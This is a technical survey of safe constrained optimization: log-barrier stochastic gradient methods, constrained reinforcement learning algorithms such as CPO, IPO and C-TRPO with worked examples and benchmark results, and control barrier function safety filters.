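The remaining assumption is an extended form of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, a standard condition in optimization. At every feasible point near the boundary, a single direction must lead away from all the nearby limits at once, with each margin growing at a rate of at least l. A corner of a square satisfies this, since the direction toward the centre increases both margins. In a convex set with a strictly feasible starting point, the direction toward that point always works. With only one constraint, the condition requires only that the constraint's slope not vanish near the boundary.

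A nonconvex region can break the condition even though it has an interior. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives a family of examples. The simplest is to minimize y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0. The feasible region narrows to a sharp point at the origin, where the two constraint boundaries face each other. The barrier minimizer has y = 6η, and its margins are 162η³ and 324η³. The smaller margin is 0.00016 at η = 0.01 and 0.00000016 at η = 0.001. Dividing η by ten therefore makes the margin a thousand times smaller and requires about 10¹² times as many readings per step. At an ordinary boundary, the same change makes the margin about ten times smaller and requires about 10,000 times as many readings.

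### The guaranteed minimum margin

Under these assumptions, Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no margin ever falls below cη, where

c = ½ · (l / (4L(2m + 1)))^m

and L bounds the slopes of the objective and constraints. The guarantee is proportional to η, like the resting margin in the one-variable example, but it drops very quickly as the number of constraints m grows. Even in the best case, where l equals L, c is 1/24 for one constraint, 1/800 for two and about 1/3,400,000 for four.

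The exponent comes from how the proof handles several nearby constraints. When the smallest margin gets too low, the next step may still reduce it, because the step responds to all the constraints together. The proof shows instead that the product of the nearby margins doesn't fall. That product can stay constant while one margin becomes very small and the others grow, so the bound has to allow for the worst such combination.

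The minimizer itself is much farther from the constraint boundaries. In convex problems, its margins are at least ηβ/(2mLR), where β is the smallest margin at the start and R is the diameter of the feasible set. This bound falls only in proportion to 1/m. For the unit-square problem, starting from the centre with η = 0.1, it guarantees a margin of about 0.002, while the actual smallest margin at the minimizer is 0.048. The guaranteed margin for the iterates on the way there is about 8 × 10⁻¹². The optimizer is very unlikely to come that close to a boundary, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

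### The price in samples

The earlier error formula largely explains why so many measurements are needed. Near the solution the margin is of order η, and the barrier gradient must be accurate to within about η. Since the error in that gradient is about ησ/margin², σ has to be of order η², which takes on the order of η⁻⁴ measurements per step.

For nonconvex problems, LB-SGD stops at a point where no small move improves the objective much, to within a tolerance ε of order η. This point may be far from the best one. Until then, the barrier gradient and the step size are both at least of order η, so each step lowers the barrier objective by an amount of order η³. The run therefore takes at most about ε⁻³ steps and ε⁻⁷ measurements. For convex problems, the result is within ε of the true optimum, and the bounds drop to about ε⁻² steps, apart from logarithmic factors, and ε⁻⁶ measurements. If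 only function values are available, both measurement bounds also grow with the square of the number of variables.

Usmanova and colleagues compare these figures with the number of measurements an optimizer needs when it knows the constraints. Such an optimizer can move any infeasible proposal to the nearest feasible point before measuring anything. For convex problems with value measurements only, a 2016 method by Francis Bach and Vianney Perchet needs on the order of ε⁻³ measurements. Usmanova and colleagues call the additional factor of ε⁻³ the "price of safety", which is 1,000 at ε = 0.1. For nonconvex problems with noisy gradients, they find the same factor relative to the ε⁻⁴ measurements that any method needs in the worst case without constraints.

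This number of measurements comes from the analysis of one algorithm. Usmanova and colleagues knew of no lower bound for convex problems with unknown constraints, so a better method might need fewer. The orders also assume a fixed number of constraints and omit a factor of 1/c⁴ in the measurements per step, which is about 10⁴⁰ for the unit square. The theory shows how the number of measurements grows as ε shrinks, but an engineer can't use it to decide how many to take.

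### Tests against Bayesian optimization

In practice, Usmanova and colleagues used between one and ten measurements per step. They compared LB-SGD with two safe Bayesian optimization methods, SafeOpt and LineBO. Both fit a probabilistic model to all past measurements and try only points predicted to be safe. SafeOpt searches the whole space, while LineBO searches along one line at a time.

In the first test, the objective pulled the optimizer toward a corner of a box in two, three or four dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.001. Over ten runs each, LB-SGD took less than a second on average in every dimension. From two to four dimensions, SafeOpt's time rose from 4 to 213 seconds and LineBO's from 8 to 41. SafeOpt was run in a faster approximate version in three and four dimensions. By four dimensions, LB-SGD also needed notably fewer measurements than either. On a second, nonconvex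 problem in four dimensions, LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO for the same number of measurements.

In 20 dimensions, with a single curved constraint, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took more than 1,000. LineBO could also get stuck at the wrong point on the boundary, because few of the lines through that point lead to better feasible points. The compass search in the extreme-barrier example got stuck at (0, 1) for a similar reason. When Usmanova and colleagues enlarged the feasible region so that the solution lay well inside it, LineBO performed well again.

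These results support the claim that LB-SGD needs little computation in high dimensions, but the noise was low. On a real machine, the number of trials usually matters more than the seconds of computation between them. SafeOpt is also designed to find the global optimum, whereas LB-SGD can converge to a local one.

### A robot that changes tasks

The largest experiment used a reinforcement learning policy with about 588,400 parameters. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a goal area while avoiding obstacles, seeing only images from its own viewpoint. By comparison, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (Kimiaei and Kungurtsev, 2025) puts the practical limit of Bayesian optimization at a few hundred variables.

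To give each robot a safe start, Usmanova and colleagues first trained it on an easier task with a larger goal area, then shrank the goal and continued training. They used three kinds of robot, with five random seeds for each. They trained the policies with LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and improves the policy on simulated trips. They combined LAMBDA with either LB-SGD or an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a penalty with a multiplier that adjusts during training.

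With the augmented Lagrangian, the costs of all three robots rose rapidly past the limit when the task changed, because the multiplier had to adapt to the new task, which is the lag of primal-dual updates described earlier. With LB-SGD, the policies stayed within the limit after the change but earned slightly less reward in the end, which Usmanova and colleagues attribute to more limited exploration. They also trained constrained policy optimization, an established reinforcement-learning method, for 10 million steps on two of the robots and 100 million on the third, and it broke the constraint on every task.

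The safety guarantee doesn't cover this experiment, because the theory assumes unbiased measurements of the constraint. LB-SGD took its margins from LAMBDA's learned model, whose errors don't average out with more simulated trips. The task also had only one constraint, so it didn't test the steep dependence on m, the number of constraints.

### Feasible policies throughout learning

Ni and Kamgarpour extended the theory to constrained Markov decision processes in which the learner has no simulator and must run each policy in the real environment. To estimate a policy's margin, the learner runs it many times, stops each trajectory after H steps and averages the discounted costs. Stopping early adds a bias that shrinks quickly as H grows. With a discount factor of 0.7 and costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted costs after step 20 add up to at most 0.003. Ni and Kamgarpour include this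 bias in the confidence bounds that set the step size.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy LB-SGD runs during learning is feasible, and the last one comes within about ε of the best possible reward. This takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Reward is usually a nonconvex function of a policy's parameters, so the general theory would only guarantee a point where small changes don't help, and reaching it would take about ε⁻⁷ samples. They get the stronger result by assuming that the policy stays random enough to keep exploring and that the family of policies is rich enough to come close to an optimal one. A small barrier gradient then implies a nearly optimal reward, apart from an error due to the limits of the policy family. Each step closes a fraction of order η² of the remaining gap, which reduces the number of steps from about ε⁻³ to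 ε⁻².

The first assumption is restrictive. Softmax, a common way to build a policy, turns a score for each action into a probability. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies violate the assumption as they become deterministic, choosing one action almost every time in each state. Keeping the scores within fixed bounds restores the assumption but rules out fully deterministic policies.

### Why zero violation on average can hide violations

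Ni and Kamgarpour compare their method, which needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, with the one in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, which needs on the order of ε⁻⁴. At ε = 0.1, that is a difference of a factor of 100. Neither method needs a simulator. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal combine primal-dual updates with constraint tightening, which makes each limit stricter by an amount κ.

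Bai and colleagues bound the average margin over all the policies the learner tries, so a policy well within the limit can compensate for one that breaks it. If a delivery robot's limit is 0.1 collisions per trip, policies that alternate between 0.02 and 0.18 average exactly 0.1, even though every second policy exceeds the limit by 80%. Tightening the limit to 0.09 would lower the average, but the policies could still alternate between 0.01 and 0.17. The one-variable primal-dual example swung around its limit in the same way. LB-SGD, by contrast, guards against such swings between policies, although each policy's own cost is still an average over trips.

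A guarantee that holds only on average may be acceptable when the total harm matters and the learner discards the intermediate policies, for instance when it trains in a simulator. If every policy runs on a real robot, a single policy with 0.55 collisions per trip may be intolerable. Other methods fall in between and guarantee only that the final policy satisfies the constraints. Ni and Kamgarpour cite one such primal-dual method, RPG-PD, with a bound of order ε⁻¹⁴.

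Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6-by-6 grid with two constraints, each limiting the time the learner spends in a marked area. They set η to 0.01, repeated each run ten times, and compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with interior-point policy optimization, which uses a logarithmic barrier with a fixed step size. All three kept their policies feasible, but for the other two this depended on step sizes that Ni and Kamgarpour had tuned by hand. Larger steps could break the constraints, so tuning them on a real system would be risky. After 4,000 iterations, LB-SGD's policy was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD's was about 0.5 from it. But LB-SGD drew 3,000 trajectories per iteration and RPG-PD drew 800, so comparing them at equal iterations favours LB-SGD. With well-tuned steps, interior-point policy optimization converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the optimal reward.

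The 3,000 trajectories were far fewer than the theory requires. For two constraints and a discount factor of 0.7, the terms in η and the discount factor alone multiply to about 3 × 10¹⁹ trajectories per iteration. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that all three methods can occasionally produce an infeasible policy. Sometimes the next update corrects it; otherwise, they return to an earlier policy, draw more trajectories and take a shorter step, but the learner has already run the infeasible policy.

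## Constrained policy optimization in reinforcement learning

LB-SGD keeps its policies feasible by taking short steps and running each policy many times to measure how close it is to violating the constraints. Most research on constrained reinforcement learning uses methods that trade weaker guarantees for larger steps and allow some infeasible policies during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) makes the limit an explicit constraint on every update, while interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective.

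### One update of CPO

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) develops CPO from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method for problems without constraints. TRPO runs the current policy, estimates how the reward would change with the policy's parameters θ, and takes the step with the largest estimated improvement within a trust region. This region contains the policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most δ on average. The KL divergence is zero for identical probabilities and grows roughly with the square of a small change.

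CPO also requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within the limit. It bases this prediction on each action's cost advantage, which is the cost that follows from taking the action in a given state minus the current policy's average cost from that state. CPO averages these advantages over the states the current policy visited, weighting actions by the new policy's probabilities, so it can evaluate every candidate policy with one batch of trajectories.

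For a network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too expensive to solve directly. CPO therefore treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the parameter change Δ, and the KL divergence as a quadratic:

maximize gᵀΔ subject to C − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, H is the curvature of the KL divergence, C is the current cost and d is its limit.

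Suppose there are two parameters, g is (4, 3), and only the first parameter affects the cost, so b is (1, 0). Let H be the identity matrix and δ be 0.005, which allows steps up to 0.1 long. Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.08, 0.06), with a predicted gain in reward of 0.50. If the margin is 0.06, the best step is (0.06, 0.08), which has a predicted gain of 0.48 and uses the whole margin.

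CPO finds this step by solving the dual problem, whose unknowns are one multiplier for each cost limit and one for the trust region. With a single cost limit there are only two unknowns, however large the network, and Achiam and colleagues give a formula for them. The step is then Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ, where λ is the multiplier for the cost limit and μ is the multiplier for the trust region. In the example, λ is 1.75 and μ is 37.5. CPO recalculates λ at every update, so it avoids the lag of primal-dual methods. A line search then shortens the step if the estimated cost or KL divergence is still too high.

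If the current policy breaks the limit by 0.05, a step of (−0.05, 0.087) brings it back to the limit and still raises the reward. If the violation is 0.15, no step of length 0.1 can remove it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as possible. Here that step is (−0.1, 0), which reduces the violation to 0.05 and lowers the predicted reward by 0.4.

CPO isn't a barrier method, because nothing in its update slows a policy's approach to the limit. A policy with zero margin is as acceptable as any other feasible policy. With a margin of 0.09, CPO takes the same step as TRPO, even though this leaves a margin of only 0.01. With no margin left, it projects the reward gradient onto the approximate constraint and moves along the limit by (0, 0.1).

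### How large a violation the theory allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The violation arises because the new policy visits somewhat different states from the old one. The proof bounds that error in three steps:

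1. The exact change in cost is the new policy's average cost advantage over the states it visits, divided by 1 − γ. Using the old policy's states instead changes the result by at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the total difference in visit frequencies.
2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the summed difference in their action probabilities. The factor is large because one changed action can affect every later state.
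3. Within the trust region, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2), by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality.

Multiplying the three factors gives the bound. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows an excess of about 140. If the cost at each time step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, with limits between 0.1 and 10. With the same ε_C, the allowed excess is then about 563, and the largest possible cost is 200. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and policy steps about 140 times shorter.

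Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy feasible by subtracting the worst-case error from the margin. They didn't use it, because its steps are likely to be too small when γ is close to 1. The weaker bound for CPO also assumes that the original problem, rather than its straight-line approximation, is solved exactly and with exact averages. It doesn't include errors from sampling or from the approximation.

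### CPO's first tests

The actual violations were far smaller. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe area. In Gather, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. They ran each point-mass task with five random seeds and each of the others with ten.

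CPO drove the cost almost directly to the limit in every task and kept it close. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually ended with a feasible policy but was less reliable at meeting the limit during training. With the ant in the Circle task, the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier λ. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations by the point mass but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For the ant in Circle, a weight of 1 led to massive costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn reward.

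In all but one of these tasks, Achiam and colleagues added a term to the cost that CPO constrained, the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This form of constraint tightening almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors, as measured by the original cost. They describe CPO without the added term as nearly satisfying the constraint.

### One update of IPO

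In place of CPO's constrained step, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, take an ordinary gradient step on a barrier objective,

L(θ) + Σᵢ log(dᵢ − Cᵢ(θ))/t,

where 1/t is the barrier weight η. The first term comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Raising the ratio increases L if the action had a positive reward advantage, but only up to a ceiling such as 1.2. For actions with a negative advantage, lowering the ratio helps only down to a floor such as 0.8. Beyond these points L is flat, so there is no further gain from changing the policy.

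An update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect trajectories.
2. Estimate the reward advantages and the expected costs.
3. Compute the gradient of L and subtract η/marginᵢ times the gradient of each cost.
4. Multiply the result by a learning rate and change the parameters by that amount.

This avoids CPO's dual problem and the curvature matrix H, and extra constraints only add more logarithms. However, the four steps don't limit how much the cost can change.

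In the two-parameter example, let t be 20, so η is 0.05. At a margin of 0.06, the barrier reduces the slope in the first parameter from 4 to 3.17. With a learning rate of 0.02, one step changes that parameter by 0.0633 and takes the policy 0.0033 past the limit. The logarithm is undefined there, and the barrier's gradient changes sign, as in the one-variable example. The slope becomes 4 + 0.05/0.0033, or 19, and the next step moves the policy another 0.38 past the limit.

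PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. Later it can flatten the reward term, but it doesn't change the barrier's gradient. LB-SGD's half-margin rule would have limited the first step to 0.03, half the margin of 0.06.

Like any logarithmic barrier, IPO needs a strictly feasible start. In the point-mass Gather task, Liu and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, but they report that an untrained policy collected about 0.8. Their pseudocode has no phase I search or recovery step, so an implementation has to use something other than the barrier until the policy becomes feasible.

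### What IPO's bound covers

Liu and colleagues claim that IPO comes within m/t of the best feasible value, where m is the number of constraints. This is the mη bound for the central path, and the proof begins the same way, with a Lagrangian whose gradient is zero at the best point of the barrier objective. They switch to minimization for the proof and conclude that this point minimizes the Lagrangian.

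That step requires convexity, or some other property that makes every point with zero gradient a global minimum. The cost and the PPO objective generally lack such a property as functions of a neural network's weights. So the point may be only a local optimum, far from the best policy, as in the earlier example of a feasible set in two pieces.

Even with convexity, the bound would apply to L, not to the policy's reward. L estimates the improvement over the previous policy, using the states that policy visited, and it is flat beyond the clipping range. With one constraint and t = 20, the theorem would put the best point of one update's barrier objective within 0.05 of the best feasible value of L. L also changes with each update, so the bound doesn't limit the gap between the final policy's reward and the best possible reward. A few gradient steps may also not reach the best point of L.

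### IPO's own results

Liu and colleagues tested IPO in the MuJoCo physics simulator on three tasks, with ten seeds each. The limits were 0.1 for the point mass in Gather, 5 for the point mass in Circle and 50 for a two-legged "half-cheetah" with a speed limit. They report learning curves but no table of final values. IPO ended with more reward and lower cost than CPO, though CPO converged faster. The primal-dual method matched IPO's final policy in Gather but varied much more during training. In Circle, it did worst when the initial λ and the learning rate for λ were both 0.01.

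IPO also handled constraints on the average cost per step, which CPO doesn't support. It met two limits at once in three Gather settings, the strictest of which allowed 0.04 bombs and 0.06 mines per episode. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the effects of actions, IPO still reached a feasible policy at a noise level of 0.5, the middle of the three levels they tested.

As t increased, reward and cost both rose and convergence slowed. Liu and colleagues therefore tune t by binary search, starting from the largest total reward a policy could earn. This is easier than tuning both the initial multiplier and its learning rate, but each trial value of t requires a training run, and some runs may end with a cost above the limit.

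### A harder benchmark

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of 18 benchmark environments for comparing constrained methods. The layouts change at the start of every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorizing one route. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with versions of TRPO and PPO that use an adjustable multiplier, and were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly by comparison. This reversed the 2017 ranking, and the result is more convincing because Achiam was also the lead author of the CPO paper.

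Ray and colleagues' proposal for scoring methods was as important as the ranking. They recommended also reporting the average cost over the whole of training, because a method can violate the limit during training and still produce a final policy that meets it.

### A barrier inside the trust region

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) say in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO tends to overshoot because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, keeps TRPO's objective but changes how it measures the distance between policies, so that a policy near the limit counts as far away.

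If the current margin is M and a step would raise the predicted cost by a, C-TRPO adds

β·[φ(M − a) − φ(M) + φ′(M)·a]

to the KL divergence. The number β sets the strength of the effect, and φ is a convex function whose slope becomes infinite at zero margin. With φ(x) = −log x and β = 1, the added distance is 0.19 for a step that uses half the margin, 1.40 for one that uses 90% of it, and infinite for one that uses it all. Every policy in such a trust region then has a positive predicted margin.

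In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used φ(x) = x log x, which performed better. Like TRPO, C-TRPO uses a quadratic approximation of the distance. With β = 1, this φ adds 1/M to the curvature in the cost direction. In the two-parameter example, where the margin M is 0.06, the curvature in the first parameter rises from 1 to 17.7. The table compares the resulting step with those of the other trust-region methods, before any line search. PCPO, the method in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), takes the reward step and then projects it back onto the approximate constraint.

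| Method | Step | Predicted gain in reward | Predicted margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.080, 0.060) | 0.50 | −0.020 |
| CPO | (0.060, 0.080) | 0.48 | 0 |
| PCPO | (0.060, 0.060) | 0.42 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | (0.007, 0.095) | 0.31 | 0.053 |

C-TRPO moves almost parallel to the limit and gives up about a third of CPO's gain in this update. But the barrier affects only the path to the optimum, because the objective is unchanged. For the problem of maximizing x subject to x ≤ 1, C-TRPO with infinitely small steps and β = 1 would move at a speed of M/(M + 1), where M is the margin. The speed is 0.5 at a margin of 1, about 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.01. The margin shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, whereas a logarithmic barrier in the objective makes x settle at a margin of η.

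Milosevic and colleagues prove a general version of this. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a policy that starts feasible stays feasible and converges to the best feasible reward. Unlike IPO's proof, theirs uses a convex form of the problem. They replace the network's weights as the unknowns with the discounted frequency of each state-action pair. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, so a finite constrained Markov decision process becomes a linear program. To transfer the result back to the parameters, they assume that the parameters can represent every policy and adjust it in every direction. Simple tables of action scores satisfy this assumption, but a neural network may not.

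The practical algorithm loses the guarantee because its steps are finite, its margins and costs are estimates, and x log x has a finite value at zero, although its slope there is infinite. At β = 1, a step that uses up the whole margin adds a distance equal to that margin. In the example, with δ = 0.005, a policy with a margin of 0.004 can therefore step right to the limit, at a total distance of about 0.004. Close to the limit, the barrier thus permits zero margin, as CPO does, though policies with predicted costs beyond the limit still count as infinitely far away.

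When a policy breaks the limit, C-TRPO minimizes the cost until it reaches a stricter threshold, which was 80% of the limit in the experiments. With a limit of 25, it resumes improving the reward only once the cost is at or below 20. Without a gap between the threshold and the limit, a policy that starts outside the feasible set can get stuck at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark of the same kind. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds. Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO's final cost was below the limit and its reward was competitive with the best, while CPO's final cost was above the limit. This average can hide violations on some tasks if the costs on others are far below the limit.

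### Twelve methods on nine tasks

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested their own method and eleven others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows five of the methods on seven of the tasks. Each entry gives the reward and then the cost over the last 100 rounds of training. Both are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. PPO-Lag is PPO with a primal-dual multiplier.

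| Task | CPO | IPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
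| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | 1.13 / 34.7 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

IPO's cost was above the limit on all seven of these tasks, and on eight of all nine. This is striking for a barrier method and very different from the results of IPO's own tests. If the average cost is above 25, the logarithm is undefined for at least some of the policies near the end of training, so the published barrier can't have held down the cost of those policies. The table doesn't show whether IPO crossed the limit during training or never became feasible. Some of the excesses are also small compared with the uncertainty. On a ninth task, Swimmer, IPO's cost was 25.6, with a 95% interval of about ±1.4.

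C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five tasks that reward running or swimming, but exceeded it on three of the four that require the robot to navigate around hazards. CPO exceeded it on four of the seven tasks shown. CSPO was the only one of the five methods with a cost below 25 on all nine tasks.

CSPO, the most successful method in this comparison, is a primal-dual method with an extra correction for violations. A primal-dual update moves the parameters further where the cost is steep, although a steep cost needs less movement to fall by a given amount. Suppose the violation is 5. If the cost changes by 10 per unit of parameter change, the limit is about 0.5 away; if it changes by 50, the limit is about 0.1 away. CSPO estimates this distance and adds a correction meant to cover a chosen fraction of it. The correction is zero for every feasible policy, so in effect CSPO adds a penalty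 with an adaptive weight rather than a barrier.

CSPO's lead calls for some caution because Belouadah and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and set the fraction separately for each kind of task, to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. CSPO also didn't always earn the most reward. On HalfCheetah, it earned 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at a cost of 15.3.

### Limits during training

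Neither comparison found a method that stayed within the limit throughout training. Milosevic and colleagues measured violations by cost regret, which adds up the excess cost of every policy that breaks the limit and subtracts nothing for policies well below it. TRPO with a primal-dual multiplier ended below the limit but had notably higher cost regret than the other methods that did so, because its cost oscillated around the limit during training. C-TRPO also ended below the limit on average, with notably less regret than the other high-reward methods but more than P3O, a penalty method that ended far below the limit and earned less reward.

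The barrier accounts for part of C-TRPO's improvement over CPO. When Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same 80% recovery threshold, its violations fell, but C-TRPO without that threshold still had lower cost regret.

CSPO also met the limits at the end of training but not throughout. Belouadah and colleagues counted the rounds after the first 30% of training in which the cost exceeded the limit, and found a small number. On the humanoid task, a violation lasted 2.3 rounds on average where the cost changed relatively little with the policy's parameters, and 6.2 rounds where it changed steeply. CSPO moves more cautiously in steep regions to avoid overshooting, so the policy stays infeasible there for longer.

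## Control barrier functions and safety filters

A policy that meets a limit on expected cost can still cause a collision on an individual trip. Control barrier functions are meant to rule this out by restricting a system's actions at every moment so that its state never leaves a chosen set. But the designer needs a model of how each action changes the state, which the policy methods in the last section don't need.

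### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The safe set contains every state x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a margin. Earlier sections wrote constraints as g(x) ≤ 0, so h corresponds to −g. For a vehicle at position x and a wall at x = 1, h(x) = 1 − x. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside.

By a classical theorem of Mitio Nagumo, this holds under mild conditions exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary. But a controller that enforced the condition only there would let the vehicle arrive at full speed and then have to stop it instantly. A control barrier function (CBF) limits the decrease throughout the set:

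dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = kh, where the constant k is called the gain. The inequality allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the boundary but prevents it from shrinking at the boundary. The function h is a CBF if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available control satisfies the inequality.

Control barrier functions come from verification. In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, which prove a system safe without computing its trajectories. A certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing along a trajectory, so no trajectory can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. In 2007, Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended this to systems with a control input, where it's enough that at each state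 some control keeps the function from increasing.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that earlier conditions were often stricter than necessary because they didn't let the margin shrink anywhere in the set. Under such a condition, a vehicle at x = 0 could never move toward the wall. The −α(h) version allows this movement. It also rules out very little, since Ames and colleagues prove that if a closed, bounded safe set is forward invariant, h satisfies the condition for some α.

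### One step of the filter

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. The controller can be a human driver or a trained policy, and the filter changes its requests only when they break the CBF condition. The usual filter assumes that the control u enters the equations of motion linearly,

dx/dt = p(x) + Q(x)u,

where p(x) is how the state would change with no control and Q(x) is the effect of each control. The filter then repeats these steps:

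1. Measure the state x and receive the requested control u₀.
2. Compute h(x) and the rate at which it would change under u₀.
3. If that rate is at least −α(h), pass u₀ on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, find the closest control that satisfies the condition by solving: minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h·(p + Qu) ≥ −α(h).
5. Apply the result and return to step 1.

Step 4 is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues cite related quadratic programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

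With one constraint and no limits on the control, there is a formula for the filter's output. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* to analyse how the filter behaves over time. Let w = Qᵀ∇h be the effect of each control on the margin, and let s be the amount by which u₀ falls short of the required rate. The filter then applies u₀ + (s/‖w‖²)w, which changes u₀ only in the direction that affects h. Suppose a robot moves in a plane with velocity u, must keep its first coordinate below 1, and is 0.25 from that limit. If α(h) = 2h and u₀ = (1, 1), the filter applies (0.5, 1).

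### A vehicle and a wall

Now take the vehicle on a line, with its velocity u as the control, a wall at x = 1 and a constant requested speed of 1. Since h = 1 − x, the margin changes at the rate −u. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(1 − x).

At x = 0 the vehicle may travel at any speed up to 2, so the filter passes the request on. It first acts at x = 0.5, where the permitted speed falls to 1. From then on, the vehicle moves at twice its remaining distance from the wall, and t time units later the gap is

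0.5·e^(−2t).

The gap is 0.068 after one time unit, 0.0092 after two and 0.0012 after three. The filter keeps the vehicle from ever touching the wall but lets it get arbitrarily close given enough time. Unlike the filter, a logarithmic barrier in the objective trades progress against nearness to the limit, so it would make the vehicle settle at a distance from the wall.

For this request, a filter with gain k first acts at a distance of 1/k from the wall. With k = 10, the vehicle keeps its full speed until it is 0.1 from the wall, then slows five times as sharply. These figures assume a perfect model, continuous filter updates, and no disturbances or measurement noise.

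### Barriers that blow up and barriers that reach zero

Ames and colleagues call h a zeroing barrier because it is zero at the edge. A reciprocal barrier, such as B = 1/h, grows without bound there, as the logarithmic barrier does. They require a reciprocal barrier to grow no faster than c/B, for some positive constant c. This limit is loose far from the edge, where B is small, and tightens toward zero as B grows near the edge.

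In terms of the margin h, the condition for B = 1/h is dh/dt ≥ −ch³. With c = 2 and a starting gap of 0.5, a vehicle that approaches as fast as this condition allows still has a gap of 0.25 after three time units, compared with 0.0012 under the zeroing barrier. The difference comes from the cube, so a zeroing barrier with α(h) = 2h³ would produce the same motion. Inside the safe set, the practical drawback of the reciprocal version is that very large values of B can cause numerical trouble on a small onboard computer.

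The two versions differ more when the state is outside the set. A reciprocal barrier is defined only in the interior, while a zeroing barrier is negative outside and its condition still applies. At x = 1.2, h is −0.2 and the condition requires u ≤ −0.4, so the filter changes the requested u = 1 to u = −0.4. The overshoot then shrinks as 0.2·e^(−2t). Ames and colleagues prove more generally that if the condition also holds in a region around the safe set, the set attracts nearby states, provided trajectories continue for all time or the set is bounded. By contrast, the slope of the logarithmic barrier in the first section pointed further out past the limit.

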